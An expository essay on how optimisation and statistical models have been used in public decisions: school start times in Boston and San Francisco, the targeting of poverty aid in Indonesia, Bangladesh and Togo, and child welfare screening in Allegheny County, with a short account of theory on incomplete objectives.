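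The objective did leave those things out. Its criterion of finishing before 4:00 treated a 2:00 dismissal as just as good as one at 3:55. The district had some indirect information about work shifts, because a parent who had arranged her job around a 9:30 start would presumably have rated 9:30 highly. It lost most of this information when it stopped maximising the survey score. The rescaling had already removed information about how much people cared. If 7:30 was their least favourite time, a parent who would find it a nuisance and one who would lose her job over it both had their rating for it set to 0. Bertsimas and colleagues also acknowledge that the survey couldn't show whether families with different incomes wanted different times because of their work schedules.

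One possible goal that the team explored with the district was a penalty for moving a school away from its current start time. The penalty would have been easy to include, but it would have protected the existing timetable, which favoured richer neighbourhoods, and the schools with the best times would have gained the most. A cap on how far any school could move in one year would have been fairer, but it would have left many teenagers with early starts for longer.

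Each explanation accounts for part of what happened. The omissions explain why a plan that did so well on its own criteria angered so many people, and they would have mattered even if every protester had been rich. The old inequalities are a reason not to treat the protests as a fair sample of what Boston's families wanted.

### What happens to the things an objective leaves out

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) prove a general result about incomplete objectives. In their model, one person always prefers more of each of several goods. A machine acts for her, but its objective covers only some of the goods. Resources are limited, so beyond some point the machine can increase one good only by reducing another. It maximizes its objective, and nobody changes that objective along the way.

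If the machine settles at some final state, every good missing from its objective will be at its lowest possible level. Otherwise, the machine could give up a little of a missing good, use the resources for a good in its objective, and get a higher score, so it would not yet have settled.

This is bad for the person if two further conditions hold. The first is that pushing the world far enough in any direction leads to something impossible or undesirable, which is typically true when each good has diminishing returns. The second is that at least one of the missing goods can fall low enough. The machine then eventually pushes the person's welfare below any given level, including the level she started from.

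Suppose a mother has 20 units of time and money to divide between her teenage son's sleep and her own free afternoons. She values each at the square root of the units it gets. The machine's objective includes only sleep.

| Units for sleep | Units for afternoons | Machine's score | Value to the mother |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16 | 2.0 | 6.0 |
| 10 | 10 | 3.2 | 6.3 |
| 16 | 4 | 4.0 | 6.0 |
| 20 | 0 | 4.5 | 4.5 |

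At first the machine helps her, because her son was getting too little sleep. After the even split, each further gain in sleep leaves her worse off, and beyond 16 units she is worse off than she would have been without the machine. The machine's score rises the whole time, so it can't be used to detect the harm.

The size of the harm depends on how the mother is assumed to value sleep and free afternoons. If the value of each good follows a square root, her total never falls below 4.5, because having no free afternoons adds nothing to it. If the last few units of each good were vital, so that its value followed a logarithm, her total would fall without limit as her free afternoons approached zero. If a unit of sleep were always worth twice as much to her as a unit of afternoon, the machine would be right to take all her free afternoons.

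The assumptions behind the basic intuition held in Boston. The objective omitted things that families valued, and the buses linked those things to the goals it included. Once the high schools left the early slots, other schools had to fill them for the district to keep reusing its buses. The harm probably also grew faster than the shift in start times, since starting ten minutes earlier is a nuisance, while two hours can make somebody lose their job.

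Some of the theorem's other assumptions didn't hold. The list of permitted start times excluded extremes such as 4 a.m., which limited how bad the result could be. The district also chose a single plan, which it could and did cancel, instead of pursuing a fixed objective indefinitely. The theorem therefore helps explain why the goods left out of the objective suffered, but its conclusion about unlimited harm doesn't apply.

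The model also includes only one person, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell leave the problem of combining many people's preferences to future work. In Boston, that problem was at least as hard as the omissions. With a complete list of what every parent cared about, the district would have known what each family stood to lose, but it would still have had to decide how much extra sleep for teenagers would justify one mother losing her job.

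An objective can also go wrong by including too much. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes an objective that gives a small reward for something useful only as a step towards the real goal. The best policy under that objective is to stay at the step and keep collecting the reward. Bus savings are also only a means, because their value depends on what the district does with the money.

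Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that two remedies work in their model. The first is for the machine to keep every good missing from its objective at its current level, so that any increase in its score is a real gain for the person. They admit that this is hard when nobody has listed the missing goods. The second is for the person to keep revising the objective. At each stage she includes the goods she would most like more of, given the resources they use, and she checks again before the machine has gone far. In the example, she would ask for more sleep and stop the machine at 10 units each. This works only if the machine wastes nothing and changes things slowly enough for her to react. Karp complained that the Boston district announced its policy first and reacted to families afterwards.

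### San Francisco's spreadsheet

In 2019 California became the first state to require later school starts, no earlier than 8:00 for middle grades and 8:30 for high schools. San Francisco's school district had to comply by the autumn of 2022. Later starts for teenagers were therefore a constraint there, whereas in Boston they had been one goal to weigh against others. In December 2020 the San Francisco district's chief of operations contacted Delarue, one of the Boston researchers. The pandemic had moved classes online, and the district wanted new start times ready for when schools reopened. Its schools had used as many as 18 start times.

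In *Algorithmic Precision and Human Decision*, Delarue, Lian and Martin (2026) describe a method they call interactive optimisation, in which people look at good solutions and then revise their goals. Lian called the underlying difficulty a chicken-and-egg dilemma, because officials understand the goals but can't solve the scheduling problem, while researchers can solve it but don't know the goals. Progress is slow if each group has to wait for the other, and the team's mathematical model of the process implies that reducing this dependence helps more than making either group faster.

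So the researchers accepted a cruder estimate of bus costs. According to the University of Virginia's Darden business school, where Delarue now works, this let them produce a schedule in tens of seconds, compared with 30 minutes in Boston. They narrowed the options to a few thousand good schedules and put them in a Google spreadsheet, where officials could tick boxes to impose conditions and see the best schedules that remained. Delarue said the aim was to find schedules that were "good enough" and would not greatly exceed the bus budget, rather than the single best one.

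An official who uses such a tool doesn't have to know the weights in advance. She can ask for nearby elementary schools to finish at the same time, see how that affects the other goals, and drop the request if it harms them too much. People often discover what they care about this way. Similarly, *Optimization Meets Participation*, by Jeloudar, Lo and Mentzer, reports that in their work on San Francisco's school assignment zones, stakeholders struggled to state their preferences before they had seen feasible maps.

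By April 2021 the district had chosen new start times. All 133 schools changed their schedules that year, each starting at 7:50, 8:40 or 9:30. Many neighbouring elementary schools finished at the same time, which let their teachers train together. The district saved nearly $5.5 million a year on transport. *Algorithmic Precision and Human Decision* calls these the first school start time changes in the United States to be driven by optimisation.

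The researchers surveyed about 27,000 San Francisco parents and staff in 2022, and a majority of those at elementary schools approved of the changes. A poster from Georgia Tech, where Delarue worked before Virginia, reports that families' average satisfaction was 3.26 out of 5. Asian families averaged 3.41, white families 3.24, African American families 2.98, and American Indian or Alaskan Native families 2.90. These differences are modest, but the overall average hides them. Boston has no comparable figures because its plan never took effect.

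The comparison may overstate the method's effect. San Francisco could cite a state law, and its schools had been closed for a year, so families had fewer current routines to disrupt. Its earliest start was 7:50, compared with 7:15 in Boston. Any of these differences could have reduced the opposition, and two cities are too few to separate their effects.

It is also unclear how far parents took part. *Let's Have a Conversation* (2026) uses San Francisco as its running example for AI agents that discuss schedules with their users, and it lists parents and principals among those who explored the options. Delarue and colleagues refer mainly to policymakers. If officials did most of the exploring, they decided which complaints became conditions, and parents who worked early shifts depended on an official thinking of them.

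Wider access would bring back a problem that Bertsimas and colleagues warned about in Boston. When a district changes times piecemeal, the most vocal and best-connected schools may benefit most. Refusing to rerun the algorithm for a single school made Boston's district look unresponsive, but it also protected schools whose parents hadn't complained. An interactive tool makes such exceptions easy to grant, so it matters who can ask for them and who sees how they affect everyone else. One option is to let stakeholders vote on the weights, as a food charity did. Planners on the Colorado River search for trade-offs in a similar way, even though they dispute the model.

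## Choosing who is poor: formulas, phone data and village meetings

A government that wants to give cash to poor households often has no record of who is poor. In many developing countries, most poor people work without payslips or tax records, so officials can't check their incomes. Economists usually measure poverty by consumption instead, meaning the value of what a household eats, buys and uses, divided by the number of people in it. Measuring consumption takes a long interview, and no government can afford to interview every household.

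One way round this is a proxy means test. Statisticians take a survey of consumption in a sample of households and fit a formula that predicts consumption from things a visitor can check quickly, such as the type of roof, whether there is a motorbike, and the number of children. Officials then visit every household, record these facts, and pay the households with the lowest predicted consumption. The other way is to hold a village meeting and ask people to rank their neighbours from richest to poorest.

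Suppose a formula estimates what a household lives on by starting at 300,000 rupiah per person per month, adding 60,000 for brick walls and 110,000 for a motorbike, and subtracting 30,000 for each child. Households that score below the poverty line of 320,000 get a grant. A couple with two children, bamboo walls and no motorbike score 240,000 and get the grant. A widow with one child, a brick house and her late husband's motorbike scores 440,000 and gets nothing. If she actually lives on 310,000, her rejection is a mistake by the government's own standard, and her neighbours could have corrected it. If she lives on 350,000, her rejection is correct by that standard, but her neighbours may still want to put her among the poorest because she has no second earner to fall back on.

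### The experiment in 640 villages

Indonesia's national cash programme, launched in 2005, paid about $10 a month to 19.2 million households. The World Bank estimated that 45% of the money went to households that were not poor, while 47% of the poor got nothing. More than 2,000 village officials refused to take part because of anger over the lists of recipients. For *Targeting the Poor* (2012), Alatas, Banerjee and colleagues worked with the government to compare the methods in 640 small neighbourhoods, one per village, with an average of 54 households each. Selected households received a single payment of 30,000 rupiah (about $3), a little more than a day's wage.

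The researchers randomly assigned the villages to three groups. In 209 of them, the government ran a proxy means test with 49 indicators and a separate formula for each district. On average, these formulas accounted for about half of the variation in consumption between households.

In another 214 villages, a facilitator hung a string across a room, with one end for the best-off households and the other for the poorest. He held up cards naming two households, asked which was better off, and pegged the cards to the string in that order. He then added the remaining households one at a time in random order. The meeting took about an hour and forty minutes, and 45% of households came. The last 217 villages used a hybrid, in which residents ranked every household at a meeting and officials then applied the formula to those near the bottom.

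The government fixed the number of recipients in each village beforehand, at about 30% of households on average, so the methods differed only in whom they picked. An independent firm had measured consumption in a sample of households before anyone heard about the programme. The poverty line was about $2 per person per day, adjusted for local prices. It counted as an error if a household below the line got nothing or a household above it got paid.

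The formula got 30% of households wrong, and the meetings and the hybrid each got about 33% wrong. That difference is significant only at the 10% level, which is weak evidence. Even the formula missed 52% of the poor. The meetings made most of their additional mistakes near the poverty line, such as picking families slightly above it. They did about as well as the formula at finding the very poorest. In a simulation with payments as large as the national programme's, the formula cut the poverty rate from 33.9% to 31.5% and the meetings cut it to 32.0%, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

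The design somewhat favored the meetings, though. A meeting can rank the households in one village but can't compare them with households in other villages, so the researchers had to set each village's quota by other means. A formula can compare households across villages, and if the researchers had let it do so, its error rate would have been about six percentage points lower than the meetings'.

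A common worry about village meetings is that local leaders will steer the money to their relatives. To test this, the researchers opened half of the meetings to everyone and restricted the other half to at most seven people chosen by the village head. Error rates were practically the same in both. Leaders and their relatives were about 7 percentage points less likely to be paid under the open meetings than under the formula, and no more likely to be paid under the closed meetings than under the formula. But the payment was only $3, which gave leaders little reason to divert it. Alatas and colleagues also warn that people might learn to manipulate the meetings if the programme continued.

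People liked the meetings much more than the proxy means test formula. Complaint boxes received an average of 0.6 complaints per village after a meeting and 1.7 after the formula was used. Among village heads, 94% thought the meeting was an appropriate method, compared with 57% for the formula. Ordinary households also wanted fewer changes to the list after a meeting, so the preference wasn't limited to heads, who might favor a procedure that gives them a role. Satisfaction was just as high where only the leaders had met, so taking part can't have been the main reason for it. The hybrid was the worst of the three because it was no more accurate than the meetings and households were about as unhappy with it as with the formula.

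### Two readings of the same result

The villagers may have been trying to identify households with low consumption and been slightly worse at it than the formula. There is some support for this in the order of the rankings. The meetings did better than the formula on the first few households they ranked and worse on later ones, which suggests that people got tired, though the pattern was only marginally significant.

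The other reading is that the villagers knew roughly who consumed little but ranked people by something else. To check this, Alatas and colleagues measured how closely each method's ranking correlated with three other rankings from their earlier survey. A correlation of 1 means the rankings are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated.

| Correlation with | Formula | Meeting | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
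| Measured consumption | 0.45 | 0.39 | 0.38 |
| Neighbours' private rankings | 0.51 | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| People's ratings of their own poverty | 0.34 | 0.45 | 0.42 |

The meetings' results matched consumption less closely and how people saw each other and themselves more closely. The second row alone wouldn't prove much, because neighbours who share a misconception would also agree in private. A shared misconception is a less likely explanation for the third row, since people presumably know how they live.

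The researchers also found that the private rankings helped predict a household's consumption even after accounting for everything in the formula, so the villagers had information that the formula lacked. They also seemed to know most of what it contained, but weighed it differently. Among households with the same consumption per person, they ranked widows as considerably poorer. They ranked large families as better off, apparently because people who live together can share a stove and a roof. They also ranked families related to village leaders as better off, perhaps because those families could expect help in a bad year. They did not penalize households that spent heavily on tobacco and alcohol. Daytime meetings drew more women but produced similar results, so the ranking did not depend much on who attended.

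In an earlier version of the paper, Alatas, Banerjee and colleagues (2010) wrote the disagreement as two objectives. The government maximises

λ₁u(c₁) + λ₂u(c₂) + … + λₙu(cₙ),

where c is a household's consumption, u(c) is how well off that consumption makes it, and λ is its welfare weight. The villagers maximise a similar sum, but in place of u(c) they have u(c, X), where X stands for things like the number of dependants or the ability to earn. Their λs may differ as well. The two sides could therefore agree on every fact about the widow and still disagree about whether to pay her.

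The same paper suggests that the villagers may come closer to what the government wants than the government's own formula does. A ministry may care about whether people can get by over several years, but measure this month's consumption only because it is measurable. In that case, the villagers who put the widow near the bottom are making a forecast. Following widows and couples with equal consumption for five years could test this. If the widows fall into poverty more often, the villagers were better at the government's own task. If they don't, and the village still wants to put them first, the disagreement is about values. The experiment lasted a few months, which is too short to show which explanation is right.

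Alatas and colleagues conclude that the formula's advantage is too small to make a strong case for overruling the villagers. That seems reasonable for a gap of three points, but it would be harder to defend where the meetings missed many more of the poorest families, as they did in Bangladesh.

### Phone records in Bangladesh and Togo

A newer method uses phone records instead of visits. Mobile operators already record when each phone makes a call, which towers it connects to, how often its owner buys credit and how many different people the owner talks to. If a survey has measured some phone owners' consumption, a machine-learning program can look for patterns in their records that go with poverty and then score the other owners. *Program Targeting with Machine Learning and Mobile Phone Data* (2022), a study of an anti-poverty programme in Afghanistan, estimates that such a model takes a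 few weeks to train, whereas the older methods typically take many months or years to set up.

Aiken, Ashraf and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Targeting of Social Protection*, made what they believe is the first direct comparison of all three methods. The charity GiveDirectly was paying about $300 each to 22,000 households in Cox's Bazar, a district in southern Bangladesh, and wanted to reach the poorest 21%. The researchers took a census of 106,000 households and measured the consumption of 5,006 of them in 180 neighbourhoods. In each neighbourhood, 12 to 25 residents met and picked out the poorest fifth. All four mobile operators supplied data on the households that consented, and the researchers used it to calculate 1,578 statistics per phone. They trained the phone model and the proxy means test on three-quarters of the surveyed households, tested them on the rest, and repeated this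 with 100 random splits.

They also reran the analysis for Togo, where nobody held village meetings. GiveDirectly and the government ran a cash programme there in 2021 that screened about 207,000 households and aimed at the poorest 29%. The accuracy figures come from a 2018 national survey matched to phone records from the same year.

| Share of the poorest households found | Bangladesh | Togo |
|---|---|---|
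| Random choice | 21% | 29% |
| Village meeting | 26% | – |
| Phone records | 32% | 50% |
| Proxy means test | 52% | 63% |

The number of payments in these tests equals the number of poor households, so each figure is also the share of payments that reach the right people. In Bangladesh, 68% of the payments based on phone records would have gone to households outside the poorest 21%. The Togo results look better partly because wealth varies more across a whole country than within one district. The Togo sample also left out households without a matched phone, while the researchers in Bangladesh included them and ranked them last. Only 4% of the Bangladeshi households had no phone, and they were no poorer on average than the others. The Afghan study found that low phone ownership can undermine the method.

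The meetings in Bangladesh were barely better than chance at identifying households with low consumption. As in Indonesia, participants favoured widows and widowers, and the organisers had asked for the lowest "socio-economic status", not the lowest consumption. But a different concept of poverty doesn't explain the result as well here, because the meetings' choices matched people's ratings of their own wealth only slightly better than they matched consumption, and the proxy means test matched those ratings better than the meetings did. Timing may have contributed, since a family's circumstances can change a good deal in the eight months between the consumption survey in March 2023 and the meetings in November. In Indonesia, the gap averaged 44 days. The proxy means test also had unusually favourable conditions, which Aiken and colleagues describe as a best case, because the researchers fitted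 its formula to households from the same neighbourhoods in the same month.

### How cost changes the answer

The proxy means test found more of the poor households than the other methods in both countries, but it requires a visit to every household. In Bangladesh each visit cost about $1.25, well below the median of $4 in published studies. The village meetings cost $2.33 per household. Scoring one more household from phone records costs almost nothing. The proxy means test and the phone model both require data from a consumption survey, which cost $46,600 in Bangladesh.

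To account for both accuracy and cost, Aiken and colleagues gave each method the same budget, subtracted what it would cost to screen everyone, and divided the rest equally among the chosen households. They then added up everyone's wellbeing using a formula that values an additional dollar at 1/c³ for a household with consumption c. A dollar given to someone living on $1 a day therefore counts eight times as much as one given to someone living on $2.

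For the Bangladeshi programme, with $5 million for 100,000 households, the proxy means test would have delivered 58.5% of the gain from perfect and costless targeting. The phone method would have delivered 45.1%, the meetings 38.8% and a random draw 32.6%. Saving on visits would have raised each payment only from $229 to $236, too little to make up for the lost accuracy. In Togo the same money had to cover twice as many households and the phone model was more accurate, so the phone method did slightly better than the proxy means test, at 68.1% to 65.7%. Its lead there is probably understated, because the researchers allow $311,650 for screening Togo with a proxy means test, which works out at the Bangladeshi price of $1.25 a visit, although they put the Togolese price at $4.

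The best method depends mostly on the programme's budget per household screened. If visits cost $1.25 each, phone records are the better choice in Bangladesh for programmes with less than $4 per household. If visits cost $4, the threshold rises to $15. The thresholds for Togo are $31 and $51. Government cash programmes in Bangladesh typically have $10 million to $300 million and must screen all 41 million households, which gives them between 25 cents and $7 per household. Using World Bank data on programme budgets, the researchers estimate that phone records would be the best method for up to 30% of countries' social assistance programmes.

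"Best" here means best according to a formula that counts only consumption. If a village pays a widow who lives slightly above the poverty line, the formula treats the payment as waste, and it leaves out any benefit from fewer complaints. The cube in the formula is also a choice. A planner who cared less about the very poorest would use a smaller power, which would make accuracy matter less relative to cost.

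Spending money on better prediction may also be a mistake. *Poverty Targeting with Imperfect Information* (Yamin, 2026) reports that basic proxy means tests in nine African countries missed 72% of the poor on average, and that machine learning has often improved targeting only modestly. Some gains are larger. *Enhancing Poverty Targeting with Spatial Machine Learning* (Gonzales Martinez and Cooray, 2025) cut the share of poor households missed in Indonesian data from 28% to 20% by accounting for neighbouring districts, though it counted the bottom 40% as poor, which makes the task easier.

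Yamin kept the same income predictions but changed the rule for turning them into payments. The usual rule gives the most to the households with the lowest predicted incomes. But an extremely low prediction is often partly an error, so this rule misdirects some money. His rule pulls uncertain predictions back towards more typical values, which reduces the largest payments and spreads the money more widely. In simulations it reached about 1.8 times as many poor people on the same budget. It achieved 24.5% of the improvement that perfect information would allow, compared with 14.6% for the usual rule and 20.7% for the usual rule with a more sophisticated predictor. Changing the rule therefore helped more than improving the predictor by his measure, which penalises any payment that lifts a household above the poverty line.

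A programme can also serve more people. *On the Meta-Design of Allocation Problems* (Fischer-Abaigar, Aiken and colleagues, 2026) shows that in a simplified model where only a small share of the population gets help, a bit more coverage does far more good than a bit more accuracy.

### Two measures of poverty in Sri Lanka

All of these accuracy figures take the measure of poverty as given. Algama, Chandana and colleagues (2026), in *Decision-Centered Evaluation of Machine Learning Poverty Maps Using Mobile Phone and Satellite Data*, give an idea of how much depends on that measure. They built poverty maps of Sri Lanka to decide which areas should get help first, treating an index of housing, utilities and possessions from the 2012 census as the true measure of poverty. They then compared that index with an official estimate of how many people in each area fall below a consumption poverty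 line.

The country has 331 divisions of the relevant size, and the two measures agreed on only 17 of the 25 poorest. A government with money for 25 divisions would therefore fund eight different ones depending on which measure it used. The machine-learning model identified 86% of the 25 divisions that were poorest by the asset index, so it would miss three or four, fewer than the eight that change with the choice of measure.

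Some of the disagreement is presumably noise, because the consumption figures are estimates. But both measures draw on the same census, and independent ones might agree even less. Assets and consumption can also diverge when, for example, a family keeps a good house long after its income has gone, like the widow with the brick walls. A better model can't help the government choose between the two measures, because the model's accuracy is measured against whichever one the government picked. A very high score could even make officials forget that they had picked one.

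### Does better AI make the village unnecessary?

The idea that computers could replace scattered local judgement is old. The socialist economist Oskar Lange, who had debated planning with Hayek's school in the 1930s, suggested in the 1960s that an electronic computer could solve a planner's equations almost instantly. But Hayek's argument was mostly about whether a planner could ever get the facts.

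In *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, Erik Brynjolfsson and Zoë Hitzig (2025) argue that AI weakens two reasons for leaving control with the people on the spot. The first is that much of what those people know is tacit or too particular to send to anyone else. The second is that the centre couldn't process it all if they did send it. AI can learn from records and examples what people do but can't explain, which turns their knowledge into something an organisation can store and copy. It also lets the centre process far more information. As both limits loosen, the efficient place for control moves from the people on the spot towards the centre.

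Letting a village decide who is poor makes sense when the value of what villagers know and can't pass on exceeds the gains from deciding centrally, such as lower costs and one standard for every village. AI reduces the value of that local knowledge. Bangladesh fits this rather well, if the goal is to find households with low consumption. A model using phone records identified the poorest households more accurately than their neighbours did, and a proxy means test, which uses a checklist of assets and household facts, was more accurate than both. However, the researchers had trained the model and fitted the checklist on other households from the same neighbourhoods. Adding the rankings from residents' meetings to the proxy means test generally didn't make it more accurate. In Indonesia, by contrast, villagers' private rankings contained some information about consumption that the assets had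 missed, so how much villagers can add seems to vary from place to place.

Economists sympathetic to Hayek reply that some knowledge doesn't exist until people act. A trader finds out what his customers will pay by offering them something, and no database could have held the answer beforehand. This is a strong objection to planning an economy, but it is weaker here because a family is poor or not before anyone holds a meeting. If discussion created knowledge about poverty, the meetings in Bangladesh should have beaten the same neighbourhoods' private opinions. But when Aiken and colleagues asked households one by one to rate their neighbours, the average ratings found 31% of the poorest, while the meetings found 26%. The objection becomes somewhat stronger over time, because a model trained on one spring's phone records contains nothing about a flood the next year until somebody surveys people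 again. The researchers did not examine how long their model stays accurate.

A more damaging reply is that people change their behaviour once money depends on it. Researchers have documented manipulation of proxy means tests. In Bangladesh, people's ratings of their own poverty tracked consumption better than either the meetings or the phone model did, but Aiken and colleagues doubt that any programme could use them, since everyone would have a reason to claim to be poor. People's knowledge of their own poverty is neither tacit nor hard to process, so Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's two limits don't cover this case. People might lie, and more computing power does little to solve that.

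*Program Targeting with Machine Learning and Mobile Phone Data* suggests that complicated models may be harder to game because nobody can see what they reward. This would probably help for a while, but people will guess at the criteria. In Bangladesh, among households with phones, the model favoured those that made fewer calls and sent fewer texts. If word of that got round, some families would presumably ring their relatives less. Families also can't show that a refusal was a mistake if they can't see the reason for it.

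The last reply is right that the village's idea of poverty is a value that should set the goal, not data that the centre has yet to collect. But a formula can still express that value. Follett and Henderson (2022) describe how in *A Hybrid Approach to Targeting Social Assistance*. They keep the proxy means test's checklist of visible facts but set the weights to match how villagers ranked each other in meetings, instead of how well each fact predicts consumption. If villagers treat widowhood as a serious hardship, the formula gives it a large weight. The method can also correct for leaders who favour their friends. An official could then score households in villages that never held a meeting by the standards of those that did.

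AI can apply the villagers' judgement about as easily as the ministry's, but it can't determine which one the ministry should use. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's argument is about where control is most efficient once a goal is set, and in Indonesia people disagreed partly about the goal. A ministry that trains its model on consumption has overruled the villagers before the model scores anybody, and the accuracy tests won't reveal this because they use consumption too.

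Letting each village apply its own idea of poverty also has drawbacks. Of two widows in identical circumstances, one may get aid and the other may not because they live in different villages. Taxpayers elsewhere are paying for the aid and may reasonably want it to go to the hungriest. A village majority could also look down on some of its neighbours, although Alatas and colleagues found no sign that the Indonesian meetings discriminated against ethnic minorities.

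They suggest an untested compromise. The hybrid in the experiment let the village speak first and the formula decide. It might work better to run the formula first and then let the village add a few very poor households that the formula missed. The ministry would keep a common standard for most of the money, and the widow living on 310,000 rupiah could take her case to the village. The widow living on 350,000 could do the same, so the ministry would have to decide in advance whether the village was allowed to add her.

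## Child welfare screening and the right to overrule a score

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, uses a statistical model to help decide which reports of child neglect to investigate. Unlike the Indonesian villagers, who corrected a poverty formula together at a meeting, a call screener and a supervisor decide whether to depart from the model's score one family at a time. They may make a serious mistake either by leaving a child in danger or by sending an investigator to question parents who have done nothing wrong. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services' undated page *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* says the county started using the model in August 2016 and describes it as still in use.

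### What the score predicts and who can overrule it

State law requires the county to investigate every report of abuse or severe neglect. The tool matters only for the remaining reports, which staff can investigate ("screen in") or decline to investigate ("screen out"). The developers built the model from nearly 77,000 reports made between 2010 and 2014, with about 800 pieces of data available for each (Allegheny County Department of Human Services, 2024). The model estimates the probability that a judge will order the child's removal from home within two years. It uses earlier reports to the agency and records from sources such as the county jail, juvenile probation, and public mental health and addiction services. Some versions have also used public benefits records.

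The tool turns this probability into a score from 1 to 20. Each number covers a twentieth of the children in the developers' test data, so a 20 puts a child in the top 5% by estimated risk, but it doesn't mean that removal is likely. *The Devil is in the Details*, an ACLU audit of the tool (Gerchick et al., 2023), reports that courts remove fewer than half of the children with the top score.

*How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) describes a process in which the screener gathers information about the report, reads the family's records and makes a recommendation before running the tool. She then passes the file to a supervisor, who makes the final decision. The tool calculates a score for every child in the report but displays only the highest.

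Under the rules in the county's 2024 review, staff sometimes see a label instead of a number. If the highest score is 18 or more and at least one child is under 16, the screen shows "high-risk protocol" and the software selects an investigation by default. If the highest score is 12 or less and every child is at least 7, the screen shows "low-risk protocol" and the default is no investigation. Supervisors can override both defaults, and the county says they do so regularly. Investigators never see the score.

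### Why predicting removal is a choice of values

A model that predicts removal predicts what an agency and a court will do, which is not the same as whether a child will come to harm. If a child suffers at home and nobody finds out, the data show no removal, and the case counts as evidence of low risk. A court-ordered removal counts as evidence of high risk even if the child would have been safe with some help for the parents. On its web page, the county describes the score as the likelihood of a child "experiencing harm within two years", but in its 2024 review it describes the score as the likelihood of court-ordered removal.

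Gerchick and colleagues point out that the tool also affects the outcome it predicts. A court is unlikely to remove a child from a family that nobody has visited, so a high score that leads to a visit makes removal more likely. Keeping the score from investigators reduces this effect, because the score can't sway them, but it still influences which families they visit.

The developers had a reason for choosing removal. An agency can train a model only on what it has recorded. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) explains that a similar team's tool for a Colorado county predicts foster care placement because this is one of the firmer signs of serious concern in an agency's records. The first version of the Allegheny tool also predicted whether somebody would report the child again. The county dropped that prediction because a high score could reflect things other than serious abuse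 or neglect, which was a judgement about what the agency is for. *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services* (2026) describes a broader complaint from researchers who study these tools, that the tools concentrate on what is wrong with a family and ignore its strengths.

The same audit found that smaller technical choices also set policy. In one of its examples, a report concerns three children aged 5, 10 and 15 with scores of 5, 10 and 18. The alleged victim is the youngest, but the tool uses the highest of the three scores, so the whole family goes into the high-risk protocol. Under this rule, 33% of households with a Black member would be classified as high-risk, compared with 20% of other households. Black households got higher scores on average than other households of the same size, so family size doesn't explain the gap.

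The choice of records also affects which families are labelled high-risk. Among reports involving Black households, 27% had somebody with a juvenile probation record, compared with 9% of other reports. Gerchick and colleagues retrained the model without those records. They measured accuracy as the chance that the model ranks a randomly chosen child whom a court removed from home above one whom no court removed. This fell from 0.739 to 0.737, while the share of affected families labelled high-risk fell by more than 10%. The data can't settle whether to keep records that add almost nothing to accuracy and bring more suspicion on some families. The county has since replaced the version they audited, though they believe several of the same design choices remain.

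The county defends the tool on grounds of accuracy. In its *Response to Ethical Analysis* (2019), the Allegheny County Department of Human Services agreed with two ethicists it had consulted that failing to use the most accurate measure of risk would itself raise ethical problems. This is a fair reply to someone who prefers unaided judgment, because before the tool, screeners sent investigators to almost half of the lowest-risk cases and dismissed one in four of the highest-risk ones. But these figures use the model's own definition of risk, so citing them doesn't answer someone who disputes that definition.

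### What screeners did when the score was wrong

Soon after the launch, a software fault caused some database queries to return zeros, so the tool displayed wrong scores for some families. Most of the wrong scores were close to the correct ones, but some were far off. Deliberately showing false scores to child welfare staff would be unethical, so the fault provided a rare test of whether people notice when a machine is wrong.

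De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated what the scores should have been and compared them with the scores staff saw and the decisions they made. Their data cover 11,802 reports from January 2015 to December 2017, before and after the tool's launch. At the time, a removal score of 18 or more carried the label "mandatory screen-in", and a screener needed a supervisor's approval to dismiss the report.

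Staff paid attention to the tool. The overall share of reports they investigated stayed at about 45%, but it rose from 58% to 71% among reports whose correct score called for the mandatory label. Staff also caught many of the errors. Among reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher, compared with about 30% of the rest. Investigators' later decisions supported these choices. More than half of the visited families whose displayed score was too low went on to receive services, compared with 15% of the others in the same range.

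Staff were worse at catching errors in the other direction. They investigated 66% of all reports with the mandatory label and 57% of those given it by mistake. They needed a supervisor's approval to dismiss these reports, which may have discouraged them from doing so.

De-Arteaga and colleagues think it helped that staff could still open the original records, which still contained the missing information, and that they had learned the job before the tool existed. Their study shows that people can catch a calculation error when they have the data to check it. It's weaker evidence that they can tell when a correctly calculated score is misleading about a particular family.

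### Racial gaps with and without the workers

Cheng and colleagues compared the decisions that staff made after the launch with a hypothetical policy of using the score alone, under which the county would have investigated every child whose displayed score was 15 or more. They first reported that this policy would have produced a gap of 20 percentage points between the investigation rates for Black and white children, and that the staff's decisions had reduced the gap to 9 points.

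The county then told the researchers that their data contained errors and sent a corrected set. Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022) repeated the analysis with the corrected data in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities"*. If staff had followed the score alone, they would have investigated 67.9% of Black children and 50.0% of white children, a gap of 17.9 percentage points. Staff using the tool investigated 50.2% and 43.1%, a gap of 7.1 points.

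The difference is partly because the hypothetical policy investigates more children overall. But the corrected figures also show that investigating only the children with the mandatory label, about a quarter of the total, would have left a gap of 11.7 points. Investigating fewer children therefore does not fully explain the difference. Interviews suggest that how workers used family records also mattered. GroupLens' *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), a blog post by the research team, describes a worker who checked criminal and medical records only for signs that the parents abused drugs. The worker said that a ten-year-old prison sentence "has nothing to do with what's going on today".

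Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, object that this comparison is purely theoretical, because the tool was never designed to run without people. They instead compare staff decisions before and after the tool's launch, using reports from 2010 to 2020. Before the launch, reports about Black children were 11 points more likely to lead to an investigation. The tool narrowed that gap by 3.3 points and the gap in removals within three months by about 1.7 points, or nearly half. Two of the three researchers helped build the tool, so their results call for some caution. The other team's corrected data show a much smaller change, from 7.8 points before the launch to 7.1 after it, but those data end in 2018 and don't cover the later versions of the tool.

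These findings are compatible because a score used alone can produce a wider gap than people do and still help them narrow their own. A narrower gap isn't automatically fairer, since children in one group may be in more danger on average. Rittenhouse and colleagues try to allow for this by comparing children with the same potential for future maltreatment. The gap also shrank by that measure after the launch.

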